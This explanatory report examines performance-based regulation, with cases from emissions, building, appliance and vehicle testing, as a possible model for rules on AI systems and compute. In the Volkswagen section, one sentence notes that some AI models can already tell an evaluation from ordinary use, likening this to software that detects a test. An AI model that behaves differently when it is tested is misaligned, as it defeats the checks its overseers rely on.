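# Performance-Based Rules for AI Systems and Computing Power, and the Agencies That Would Run Them

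## What is a performance-based rule, and when does it work?

A performance-based rule is a legal requirement that sets a result a firm must reach, or a limit it must not exceed, and lets the firm choose how to comply. An emissions limit is the usual example. A power station must keep its output of a pollutant below a stated level, but its owner may install a filter, change the fuel or run the plant less. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to make the walls of a house solid and a ship tight, but let him choose the method.

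U.S. policy officially favors performance-based rules. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866, which later administrations kept in force, told agencies to specify performance objectives rather than the manner of compliance. Circular A-4, the federal government's 2003 guide to regulatory analysis, describes performance standards as generally superior to design standards. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, discusses both documents and adds that agencies often write design standards anyway.

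A legislature that wanted to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through performance-based rules would have to decide what to measure. It could limit the amount of computing that goes into a model, what the model can do, or the risk it creates.

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Several laws define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, by the amount of compute used to train it.

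Training is the process that produces a model. Software runs the model on large quantities of data or practice tasks and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, step by step, so that its outputs score better. A developer can also train a finished model further.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a question or a piece of software. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but total inference compute grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each problem.

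A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack or complete a research task. Testers give the model a set of tasks, some tools and a budget of time or money, and score the results. The score depends on the tasks, tools and budget as well as on the model.

### Three rules for one hazard

A prescriptive rule specifies the design or equipment a firm must use, or the action it must take. Lawyers and economists also call it a design standard or a technology-based standard. For a chemical plant that stores a toxic gas, such a rule might specify the type of valve on every tank and the interval between inspections. An inspector can verify compliance by looking at the valves and the logbook.

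A performance-based rule for the same plant might cap the concentration of gas in the air that workers breathe. The firm could meet the cap with tighter seals, stronger ventilation, a smaller stock of the gas or a different chemical. The inspector would then need an instrument to measure the gas and a method that the firm could not easily dispute.

Under a management-based rule, the firm must assess its own risks, write a plan and follow it. American law has such a rule for this hazard. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, and in 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a regulation on "process safety management". According to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), each firm must analyse what could go wrong in every process that uses a listed chemical, and rank the processes by factors such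 as the number of workers an accident could affect. It must then choose its own controls, such as valves, write operating procedures for normal and emergency conditions, certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, management-based rules apply at the planning stage of a firm's work, prescriptive rules at the acting stage, and performance-based rules at the output stage. Some management-based rules require only a plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan for using less and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but they have no legal duty to carry it out.

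### A difference of degree

The distinction between requiring a result and requiring a means is less sharp than these definitions suggest. In 1981 Patricia Wood, who was not wearing her seat belt, became quadriplegic when the General Motors car she was riding in hit a tree. She sued the company for not fitting an air bag. By law, federal vehicle rules had to be performance standards, and she argued that a suit demanding a particular design could therefore never conflict with them. The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit rejected this argument in *Wood v. General Motors Corp* (1988). It observed that a performance standard requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark is "not very different from a design standard ...". The crash-protection standard at issue mixed the two, since it concerned the protection of occupants but named seat belts as one of the accepted means.

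Montgomery and colleagues think the court's example shows a lack of imagination. An infrared system may one day cost less than lamps, and a rule about seeing would permit it while a rule about lights would not. Their reply is fair, and it means the two rules differ in how they treat methods that nobody has yet invented or made affordable.

Performance-based rules also vary in precision. Coglianese and colleagues compare two rules about vegetation beside a railway. One requires that it not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility; the other requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both set a result, but the first leaves far more to the judgment of the railway and the inspector. A very precise rule can leave a firm little more freedom than a prescriptive one would, for example if it specifies the performance of one pump in an industrial process or the computer model the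 firm must use to prove its facility safe.

### From metric to revision

A 1980 guide by David Hemenway, which Montgomery and colleagues cite, divides a performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. An agency that has to run the rule for years needs more parts: a metric, a limit, a test procedure, evidence of compliance, checking, sanctions and revision.

The metric is the quantity the rule measures. The agency must find one that tracks the harm closely and that someone can measure at an acceptable cost. Coglianese and Lazer accept a proxy for the harm if the two are well correlated. They give the example of carbon dioxide, where an agency can calculate a plant's emissions from its inputs, without a detector on the chimney.

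To set the limit, the agency must either decide how much risk is acceptable or find out what the industry can achieve with known technology. Basing the limit on risk is harder because the agency must understand how each extra unit of the metric changes the harm, such as how much illness follows from a given emission. Coglianese and colleagues note that scientists sometimes understand such relationships poorly. If no existing product can meet the limit, the agency is betting that firms will invent one in time.

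The rule also needs a test procedure, a written method of measurement that specifies the conditions, sampling and scoring. Writing it takes staff who know the technology nearly as well as the industry's own engineers do. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes how US regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average adult man, and the bags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. Rare disasters pose a worse problem, because the agency can't wait for a reactor to melt down to measure safety. It has to rely on a prediction from a model, usually one that the firm has built. Participants at a 2002 workshop that Coglianese and colleagues convened in Washington worried about relying on firms' models. One of them spoke of "legitimate self-delusion," in which a firm interprets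 its own model in its favor and too few outsiders understand the analysis well enough to object.

The law must also specify who has to prove compliance and with what evidence. Many regimes accept self-certification, in which a firm declares that it complies, usually based on its own tests. An agency that allows this needs the power to demand the underlying data in a form its staff can compare across firms. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, counts the burden of proof among the features that make one performance-based rule work quite differently from another.

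An agency needs access to a firm to check its results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies may inspect chemical facilities without notice under the EPA's accident-prevention rule, and the EPA has tried out private auditors, including insurers' engineers. These checks cost money and can reduce the freedom that a performance-based rule is meant to give firms. One workshop participant feared that an agency watching every firm's results closely enough would end up "essentially running everything again".

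To deter a firm, a sanction has to outweigh what the firm gains by breaking the rule. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in the US National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries, explains why the threat of paying for an accident may deter too little. Managers may believe that no accident will happen. Bankruptcy and insurance limit what the firm could lose, and the firm may gain more from misconduct than it would lose to the penalty. An agency that can penalize a failed test can act before an accident happens.

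Finally, the agency must be able to revise the test. The United States once required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass only a child-resistance test. Many adults also struggled to open the containers, so they left aspirin bottles open after first use, which raised the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to write a standard that also covered ease of opening for adults. To make such changes sooner, an agency needs ongoing data from actual use, including data on harms the test doesn't measure, and the legal power to change the test in response.

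### Which rule for which industry

An agency cannot build this chain for every hazard. Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm usually knows better than the government how to reduce the harm it causes, but has little reason to spend money on doing so or to reveal what it knows. The choice of rule then depends on how much it costs the government to measure the output and how much the industry's firms differ from one another and change over time.

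A performance-based rule is workable when measuring output is cheap. It then generally costs less than a prescriptive rule, because each firm can choose its own cheapest method. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, a prescriptive rule is workable too, because the agency has to find a good method only once. An agency can use either type in an industry that meets both conditions. The choice is difficult when firms are dissimilar or change quickly and nobody can measure their output well. Coglianese and Lazer think the theoretical case for a management-based rule is strongest in such industries, and some scholars say AI is one of them.

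Meat processing illustrates this reasoning. The law requires inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a practice nicknamed "poke and sniff", but microbes are hard to detect that way. In 1996 the department kept those inspections and added a requirement that processors analyse their own hazards. A firm must identify the points where it can control contamination and choose a limit for each, such as a temperature. It must monitor those points and write down what it will do when a reading passes the limit. The department does not approve the firm's plan in advance, but it may read the records and take its own samples. A firm that ships contaminated meat breaks the rule regardless of its plan.

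Measurement problems remain under such a rule. The agency has to decide what counts as good management, which Coglianese and Lazer regard as ambiguous, and a firm may write a plan that looks expensive but never carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer also present their scheme as a general guide that holds only when other things are equal. Coglianese and colleagues add that it matters how serious a mistake would be. The participants in their workshop thought that requiring a particular design might be safer when a failure would be grave and engineers already have a design that works.

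The National Academies use two other distinctions to sort rules into four types. A rule can require either a means or an end, and it can address either one contributing cause (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular valve; inspect equipment at a fixed interval. Usual name: prescriptive | Keep sulfur dioxide below a limit; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time. Usual name: performance-based |
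| Macro | Analyse threats; run a safety management programme and revise it regularly. Usual name: management-based | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards; avoid a transport accident. Usual names: general duty, liability |

The grid helps clear up confusion over names. Some professionals call a required safety management programme "performance-based", although it commands actions and sets no result. On the grid, emissions trading is a micro-ends rule rather than a separate kind of rule, and each firm's limit depends on the number of permits it holds. Coglianese and Lazer's scheme lacks the macro-ends corner, which contains general duties to prevent harm. Such a duty leaves the firm free to choose how to prevent harm, but an inspector has nothing to measure until something has gone wrong. The National Academies consider liability after the event unacceptable as the only control on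 harms that could be catastrophic.

The National Academies observe that regulators usually pair a management-based rule with narrower rules about particular sources of risk. Their report as a whole warns against choosing a rule from a generic list of advantages and disadvantages. An agency that grants flexibility must still be able to audit and inspect.

### The argument for performance rules, and the evidence

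The theoretical case for performance-based rules rests mainly on two claims. The first is that they lower the cost of compliance by letting each firm choose its own method, whereas a prescriptive rule imposes one method on all firms. Firms differ in their equipment, sites and staff, so a method that is cheap for one may be ruinous for another, and managers know their own circumstances better than an agency does. Emissions trading also lets firms vary how much they cut, since a firm that can cut pollution cheaply cuts more and sells its spare permits to a firm that cannot.

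The second claim is that performance-based rules leave room for innovation. A firm that finds a cheaper way to reach the required result can use it at once, whereas under a prescriptive rule the new method might be illegal until the agency rewrites the rule. Montgomery and colleagues add that a rule that names a technology guarantees a market to whoever sells it, so sellers have a reason to lobby for such rules.

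Each of these arguments has a weakness. Finding a method costs money, and small firms may prefer to be told what to do. Uniform limits still hold firms with very different costs to the same standard. Test procedures can also remove the flexibility that a rule appears to offer. Montgomery and colleagues quote Coglianese's account of US limits on nitrogen oxides from engines, where the EPA added testing requirements over decades until manufacturers employed teams of engineers just to understand them.

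The case for performance standards lacks direct measurement. At the 2002 workshop, Coglianese and colleagues asked officials from a dozen agencies and a group of leading researchers for any systematic study that compared performance standards with the alternatives. They also searched the academic literature and asked an international mailing list on regulation, but found none. Several participants still believed that performance standards were better in the vast majority of situations. Fifteen years later, Coglianese described the reasons for preferring them as still "largely theoretical and conjectural". He attributed the lack of evidence partly to the lack of a clear taxonomy, because researchers cannot easily compare a loose duty to keep a building dry with a numerical limit on a chimney's emissions, though both are called performance standards.

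In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese lists four dangers of performance-based rules, though he does not conclude that governments should give them up: litigation that continues as before, fraud (Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits for seven years), compliance with the letter of a test but not its purpose, and neglect of whatever the test leaves out. He concedes that any type of rule can suffer from these problems, but argues that performance-based rules may make some of them more likely because they focus attention on one narrowly specified goal. His evidence is a set of cases, which proves that the failures happen but cannot show how often, or whether prescriptive rules for the same products would have done worse.

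### New Zealand's leaky buildings

One of the most expensive known failures of performance-based rules happened in house building. In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but let designers and builders choose the cladding, framing and joints. Local councils checked plans and building work, or owners could hire private certifiers to do it instead.

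Builders adopted new styles and materials, including smooth sealed claddings fixed over untreated timber frames with no gap behind the cladding for drainage. Rain got in at joints and cracks and could not get out, so the frames rotted. The accountancy firm PwC later produced a consensus forecast of 42,000 failed dwellings. It put repair and associated transaction costs at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *Regulating the Building Industry*. That is about NZ$269,000 per dwelling.

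Several parts of the system were weak at once. "Undue dampness" is a loose limit with no number. A council officer could look at a new wall but could not measure whether it would still be dry ten years later. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of the country's building controls, says the central difficulty is that nobody can accurately measure in advance how a novel technology will perform in all the circumstances of its use. Experience from the field might have made up for that, but many separate local authorities did the checking, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* finds that the feedback loops between them and the rest of the system were weak. It also finds that insurance and negligence law, which might have penalized bad methods, could do little to identify the main causes of leaking or put a price on them. By Coglianese and Lazer's conditions,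 the industry was a poor candidate for a performance-based rule from the start, because its output was hard to observe and its methods were changing.

Researchers disagree about how much the type of rule was to blame. Earlier reviews held the performance-based law responsible, and Gill (2016), in *Regulatory Coherence*, uses building controls as his example of regulatory change that failed. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, question that explanation and propose a different one. PwC estimated the cost of repairing the failures but did not compare it with any savings from the new code on the many buildings that stayed dry, so its estimate cannot settle the dispute. In 2004 the government introduced a more conservative regime that was still performance-based.

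In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Peter May compared building and fire safety with food safety and nuclear power, three fields in which regulators had moved from prescribing actions towards regulating systems or results. He found gaps in accountability in all three, and warned that such gaps can undermine the regime's performance and allow subtle forms of capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator.

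## What have appliance and vehicle tests shown?

A technician can measure a refrigerator's electricity use by connecting it to a meter for a few days, whereas New Zealand's councils could not measure whether a new wall would stay dry. Appliances are therefore good candidates for a performance-based rule under the conditions that Coglianese and Lazer set out. Cars are too, because a laboratory can measure their fuel use and exhaust gases cheaply. Regulators have decades of experience with both, and many of the problems they have had came from the tests.

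The US Congress passed the first national efficiency standards for appliances in 1987, and the Department of Energy (DOE) now sets them for roughly 60 household and commercial products. Most of these standards cap a product's energy use or require a minimum efficiency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act*, the programme also includes some design standards, for parts such as switches and dials.

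### From the limit to the penalty

Federal regulations limit how much energy a refrigerator can use, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, based on its size. For a model with a top freezer, automatic defrost and no icemaker, the online edition of the regulations (eCFR) gives the maximum as 8.07 × AV + 233.7, where AV is the adjusted volume in cubic feet. Adjusted volume counts freezer space more heavily because a freezer has to be colder. A model with an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet can use up to about 395 kWh a year.

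A built-in refrigerator of the same type and volume has its own formula, which allows about 448 kWh. Separate classes keep designs on the market that a single limit might eliminate. They also make the rule less neutral between designs than the textbook definition of a performance-based rule suggests.

These limits date from 2014 and came out of an agreement between manufacturers and efficiency advocates. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a coalition that supports such standards, the Department of Energy adopted new ones in 2024 after another agreement. They will cut energy use by about 10 to 15 percent, starting in 2030 for refrigerators with the freezer on top. The department confirmed the dates in its *Energy Conservation Program* notice after finding no reason in the public comments to withdraw the rule.

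A laboratory produces the annual figure by running the refrigerator with its doors shut in a 90°F room, far warmer than most kitchens. The extra heat stands in for the warm air and food that enter a refrigerator in daily use. The written procedure is very detailed. The equivalent text for freezers, reproduced on the customs-information site CustomsMobile, adopts an industry method for measuring volume and energy use, then lists exceptions to it, including which accessories count when a technician locates the top of the cabinet.

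Units from the same production line vary in how much electricity they use, so the DOE also regulates how a manufacturer calculates the electricity use it declares from a few tests. The manufacturer must select units at random and test them. The sampling rule in Part 429 of the energy regulations, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, requires the declared figure to be at least as high as both the average reading and the upper 95 percent confidence limit divided by 1.10.

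The confidence limit is a cautious estimate of the average for every unit of the model, including the ones nobody tested. Its formula is

upper limit = mean + t × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the readings spread) and n is the number of units. The multiplier t comes from a statistical table and is large for small samples: 6.31 for two units, 2.35 for four. Dividing by 1.10 builds in a tolerance. In effect, the manufacturer needs 95 percent confidence that the true average is no more than 10 percent above the declared figure.

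The invented readings below, in kWh a year, show how this works for the refrigerator with a limit of 395.

| Readings | Mean | Upper confidence limit | Upper limit ÷ 1.10 | Lowest figure the manufacturer may declare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380, 388 | 384 | 409 | 372 | 384 |
| 364, 404 | 384 | 510 | 464 | 464 |
| 364, 374, 394, 404 | 384 | 405 | 369 | 384 |

All three samples have the same mean, which is below the limit. With only the readings of 364 and 404, the manufacturer would have to declare 464 kWh and could not sell the model. Testing two more units lowers the declared figure to 384 kWh. With only two units and this mean, a difference of more than about 12 kWh between them raises the declared figure. A manufacturer can therefore keep uncertainty from raising the figure by making more consistent products or by testing more of them. Older guidance from the Department of Energy rules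 out a sample of one under any circumstances.

The manufacturer then certifies its own model. A Department of Energy (DOE) rule requires manufacturers to report on each model before it goes on sale and again every year. The DOE doesn't have to repeat the test first, so the calculation protects buyers from samples that are unrepresentative by chance, but not from a manufacturer that picks its best units or invents the readings.

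The department has other powers for that. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification, Compliance, and Enforcement for Consumer Products and Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2021) includes sections on subpoenas and imported products. The DOE can also test a refrigerator from a shop and, if it appears to fall short of the standard, order the manufacturer to supply more units for a formal enforcement test.

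In that test, uncertainty favors the manufacturer. According to the text on FindLaw, the DOE calculates a band around the legal limit from the spread of its own readings. Suppose four units average 405 kWh against a limit of 395, with a standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n) of 4. The top of the band is 395 + 3.18 × 4, or about 408, so the DOE cannot find a violation on that sample even though the average is over the limit. An average of 410 would be a violation, and the manufacturer would face a civil penalty of several hundred dollars for each unit sold, or tens of millions of dollars for 100,000 refrigerators.

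The DOE was slow to use these powers. *Energy Star Program* (2010), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that the department entered into its first consent decree to enforce efficiency standards in January 2010, with Haier America. A defective part may have made four of Haier's freezer models use more energy than the company had reported, and Haier agreed to repair them in customers' homes for free.

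### A label for products that did not exist

The same GAO report describes a test of ENERGY STAR, a voluntary label for products that use less energy than the legal limit, generally by 10 to 25 percent. The EPA started it in 1992 and later ran it jointly with the DOE. By 2009 more than 40,000 product models carried the label. The label was worth money to manufacturers because federal agencies had to buy efficient products and Congress had put nearly $300 million into rebates for consumers who bought labelled appliances.

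Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators set up four fictitious manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone. All four became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks, without a call or visit from the programme. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist, with energy figures that met the label's criteria. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

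Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a gasoline-powered clock radio about the size of a small generator. EPA officials told GAO that probably no one had read the radio's description, because an automated system checked the energy figures and flagged only unusual ones. The program also approved an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster attached. Staff questioned a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, but accepted an email from GAO's fake company confirming the figure.

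Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Staff rejected a ventilating fan after learning from the designated testing body that it had never tested the fan. They also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. They accepted the company's word that the air cleaner met a safety standard, without contacting the laboratory responsible. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among those that received no answer.

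GAO's test measured how easily a dishonest company could obtain the label. It cannot be used to estimate how many real products fell short of their claims, because GAO chose the products deliberately and did not examine the checks made after products went on sale. Officials cited those checks in their defense, including tests that companies ran on each other's products. Competitors have a good reason to look for cheating, but they can test a product only once it is on the market, and the EPA's own later tests covered only products with high sales.

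Energy Star was already planning stricter checks when GAO published its report. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, describes how the programme then revised its standards and certification. From 2011 the EPA required manufacturers to have their products tested in an EPA-recognized laboratory and certified by an independent body. Those bodies also retest a share of certified models each year. These checks address invented data, which regulators have also found in utilities' performance reports, but they do less about real products that perform unusually well in the laboratory.

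### Products that behave differently in the laboratory

That problem came up in 2008, after competitors complained about the energy figures for some LG refrigerators. The test procedure required technicians to leave the automatic icemaker inoperative, and LG treated this as permission to leave off nearby heaters that ran when the icemaker was in use. A customer who made ice therefore used more electricity than the label indicated.

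LG and the DOE signed an agreement on test methods in November 2008, but then disagreed about what it required. The DOE ordered LG to remove the ENERGY STAR label from some models by January 20, 2010, and the two went to court. In December 2010 the department also issued a revised test procedure, which took effect in stages the next year. It added the energy for icemaking to the metric, captured the whole defrost cycle and clarified the temperature settings. The old wording had left room for argument about what the icemaker included, so the remedy had to include revising it.

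Volkswagen's case was more serious because its engineers wrote software to detect the test. Laboratories measure a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, as a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. In a September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA said the software recognized the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

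When those inputs matched the test, the engine's computer ran the emission controls fully. At other times it switched to what Volkswagen called a "road calibration", which made the controls less effective. The EPA said the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The notice covered about 482,000 diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, and Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Any product with a computer could likewise behave differently during a test it can recognize, and some AI models can already tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

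The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, found the excess emissions by hiring engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers connected to the exhaust. The engineers published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat had both passed on a laboratory dynamometer, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW was generally at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road.

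Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Engineers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, tested the updated cars in 2015 and still found high emissions on the road. They then designed a new laboratory test that repeated one section of the standard schedule, and emissions rose as the test went on. When the regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted to using software to cheat emissions tests.

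In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, of which about $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States. The law had carried penalties throughout the seven years of cheating, which suggests that they failed to deter the engineers and managers involved because detection was weak and they did not expect to be caught.

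The EPA had less excuse than this history might suggest, because in 1998 it had settled with seven truck engine manufacturers over software that raised emissions on the highway. A week after it accused Volkswagen, it told all car manufacturers that it might add tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. It could do this because US law limits emissions on the official test and separately bans "defeat devices", which are equipment or software that weaken emission controls in normal driving. The official test still determines whether a car meets the limit, while the unannounced tests are used to detect cheating.

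### Europe's official and actual fuel use

A manufacturer can improve its test results without any such device. European carmakers had strong reasons to lower their test results for carbon dioxide, which a car emits in proportion to the fuel it burns. The European Union (EU) limited the average emissions of each company's new cars, and many countries based car taxes on the official figures. Those figures came from a laboratory test that dated largely from the 1970s and 1980s and used gentle acceleration and generous tolerances.

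The ICCT compared official emissions figures with records from drivers, leasing companies and motoring magazines. Real emissions exceeded the official figures by less than 10 percent for cars sold in 2001 and by about 40 percent for those sold in 2015. Driving habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the wider gap. Much of the increase came from the way manufacturers prepared cars for the test, with a low test weight, favorable tires and a full battery. Many of these practices were legal, but they fit the definition of gaming because they improved the measured result without a matching cut in real emissions.

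From 2017, the EU used a new laboratory test with faster, more varied driving and tighter conditions. The new test closed part of the gap at first, but the ICCT estimated from German drivers' data that the gap then grew from about 8 percent for cars registered in 2018 to 14 percent for those registered in 2022. A better test may become less accurate as soon as manufacturers learn how to prepare for it.

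Also in 2017, the EU began to require on-road tests for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Regulators allowed a margin because traffic, weather and hills make each trip different, and portable instruments are less exact than laboratory ones. At first, a new diesel model could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Even that was far below what many diesel cars had been emitting, and software could no longer identify the test by a fixed schedule. The EU later reduced the margin in steps.

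Since 2021 the EU has required nearly every new car to record its lifetime fuel consumption. Manufacturers and inspection centers pass the data to the European authorities. In 2024 the European Commission published results for about 600,000 cars. Petrol and diesel cars used around 20 percent more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge, emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures. The test procedure assumed that owners would drive on battery power much more often than they did.

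The meters give regulators measurements from ordinary use at little cost per car, which laboratory tests cannot do. So far the EU has used them mainly to monitor the gap between laboratory and real-world results and to correct assumptions, including the one about hybrids. A company's legal compliance still depends on the laboratory figures, even though they are less accurate, because a manufacturer does not control how its customers drive or whether they charge their cars.

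### A court's definition of an objective test

On-road tests are more realistic but somewhat less repeatable. U.S. vehicle safety law limits how much repeatability a regulator can give up, because Congress required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". The Sixth Circuit explained what that phrase means for a test in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered carmakers to protect people in crashes without relying on them to fasten a seat belt. At the time, only about 20 to 30 percent of people used lap belts. The rule set injury limits for a crash dummy, including in a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles an hour, but did not name a device. It required full protection by August 1975. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers argued that only an air bag could meet these limits, and that air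 bags were not ready.

The court rejected much of their case. It held that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist in finished form, as long as it did not demand the impossible. It also accepted the agency's choice of automatic protection over belts. But it found the dummy inadequate. The specifications came from an engineering society, whose own committee had said they were only a guide. They allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. Two dummies could meet the chest specifications and still give very different readings, and the head's construction was too loosely defined.

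According to the Sixth Circuit, an objective test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". It must also follow a rational procedure, and compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than opinion. The judges based this on the burden the law places on manufacturers, which certify their own cars and face heavy penalties if they are wrong. Without a repeatable test, a manufacturer cannot know whether the agency will get the same result.

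As a compromise, the agency had offered not to find a violation when a car passed the manufacturer's test but failed the agency's own, if the dummies caused the difference. The court called this assurance "illusory", because officials would have to judge what had caused the difference. It struck down the paragraph on the dummy and told the agency to delay the requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy. In the court's view, the agency could require a manufacturer to invent a safety device, but should not make it invent the instrument for measuring that device at the same time.

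Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought the law distinguished the safety standard (the injury limits) from the methods of checking compliance. He also thought the majority had defined "objective" too broadly and that the agency could ask the industry to help develop the test. In practical terms, he worried most that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that promised to save lives.

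He was partly right about the delay. An appeals court later recounted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that the 1972 rule met resistance in both the courts and Congress. The Sixth Circuit heard another challenge from Ford, to a later amendment of the same standard. Front air bags were not required in all new American cars until the 1998 model year, although political opposition and changes of administration caused much of the delay. The agency did solve the technical problem. It now defines a crash dummy through detailed drawings, calibration tests and assembly instructions, so that different laboratories can get comparable results.

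The court said it did not need to decide the manufacturers' other argument, that the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury. A test can therefore be objective in the court's sense and still measure the wrong thing. The air bags that endangered children passed repeatable tests on dummies the size of an average man. A fixed schedule is also easier for software to recognize, as Volkswagen showed. The EPA uses a repeatable test to decide compliance and unpredictable ones to look for cheating. This combination gets some of the benefits of both, but it needs a legal ban on cheating that does not depend on the official test.

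### Late standards and large savings

A regulator also has to update its limits as technology improves, and the DOE did this badly for decades. In 2007, GAO's *Energy Efficiency* reported that the department had missed all 34 deadlines Congress had set for standards in 20 product categories, by anywhere from less than a year to 15 years. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that 24 of the 34 standards were still unfinished. The DOE had completed its work only for refrigerators and freezers, small furnaces and clothes washers, and not for products such as dishwashers, water heaters and kitchen ranges.

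Analysts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a DOE research center, estimated that the delays would forgo at least $28 billion in savings by 2030 for the four types of consumer product that use the most energy. In its response, as summarized by GAO, DOE objected to blaming any one official or office and said that the report overlooked much of the department's recent work. DOE planned to catch up mainly by raising productivity, but GAO was uncertain whether the plan would work. Even with a good test, an outdated limit has no effect on a manufacturer that already meets it.

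The standards that did take effect seem to have saved a lot of energy. In 2007, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research group that campaigns for efficiency, forecast that existing standards would save about 5 quadrillion British thermal units ("quads") in 2020, or 4 percent of projected US energy use that year. The forecast savings included about 400 billion kWh of electricity. ACEEE also expected the standards to cut peak demand by the equivalent of 480 power plants of 300 megawatts each.

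These figures are forecasts by supporters. Nobody can measure energy savings directly, so analysts have to estimate what manufacturers would have sold without the standards. Refrigerators provide some more direct evidence. In the mid-1970s a typical new American refrigerator used around 1,800 kWh a year, more than four times the limit for the model described above. State standards, higher electricity prices and better insulation and compressors contributed to the decline since then, so the federal programme is not responsible for all of it. But a decline of that size, in a product that most households own, makes the large estimates credible.

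The evidence for labels is weaker. ENERGY STAR reported that it saved consumers more than $19 billion in utility costs in 2008, but that figure depended on unverified product data, which GAO later showed was easy to fake. GAO's *Energy Efficiency*, a separate review, found that the DOE did not measure the savings from the yellow EnergyGuide label on appliances, although the law required it to.

### The rollbacks since 2025

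The programme now faces political opposition. In May 2025 the DOE proposed to eliminate or scale back 47 regulations, including 17 product standards it wanted to rescind. It estimated that the changes would save $11 billion, but the Appliance Standards Awareness Project estimated that they would add $43 billion to consumers' utility bills. The same month President Trump signed resolutions repealing three recent standards, for gas tankless water heaters, commercial refrigerators, and walk-in coolers and freezers.

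Rescinding an established standard is harder, because an "anti-backsliding" clause in the law bars the DOE from weakening one. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects the department to argue that the clause protects only standards that Congress wrote into the statute, not those the DOE later set by regulation. In one of its proposals, the Department of Energy (2025) also asked whether the clause applies to battery chargers at all, since the statute sets no minimum standard for them. Efficiency advocates and a group of states have prepared to sue.

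Manufacturers of the affected products and their trade associations filed more than 30 comments against the rescissions and none in favor, according to *Biden's DOE Set Invasive Rules Over Your Stove, Furnace, and Washer* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. Some feared a flood of cheap, inefficient imports. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* adds that companies had already invested in efficient products and would be at a disadvantage if the rules disappeared. Firms that have spent money to meet a limit often want their competitors to have to meet it too.

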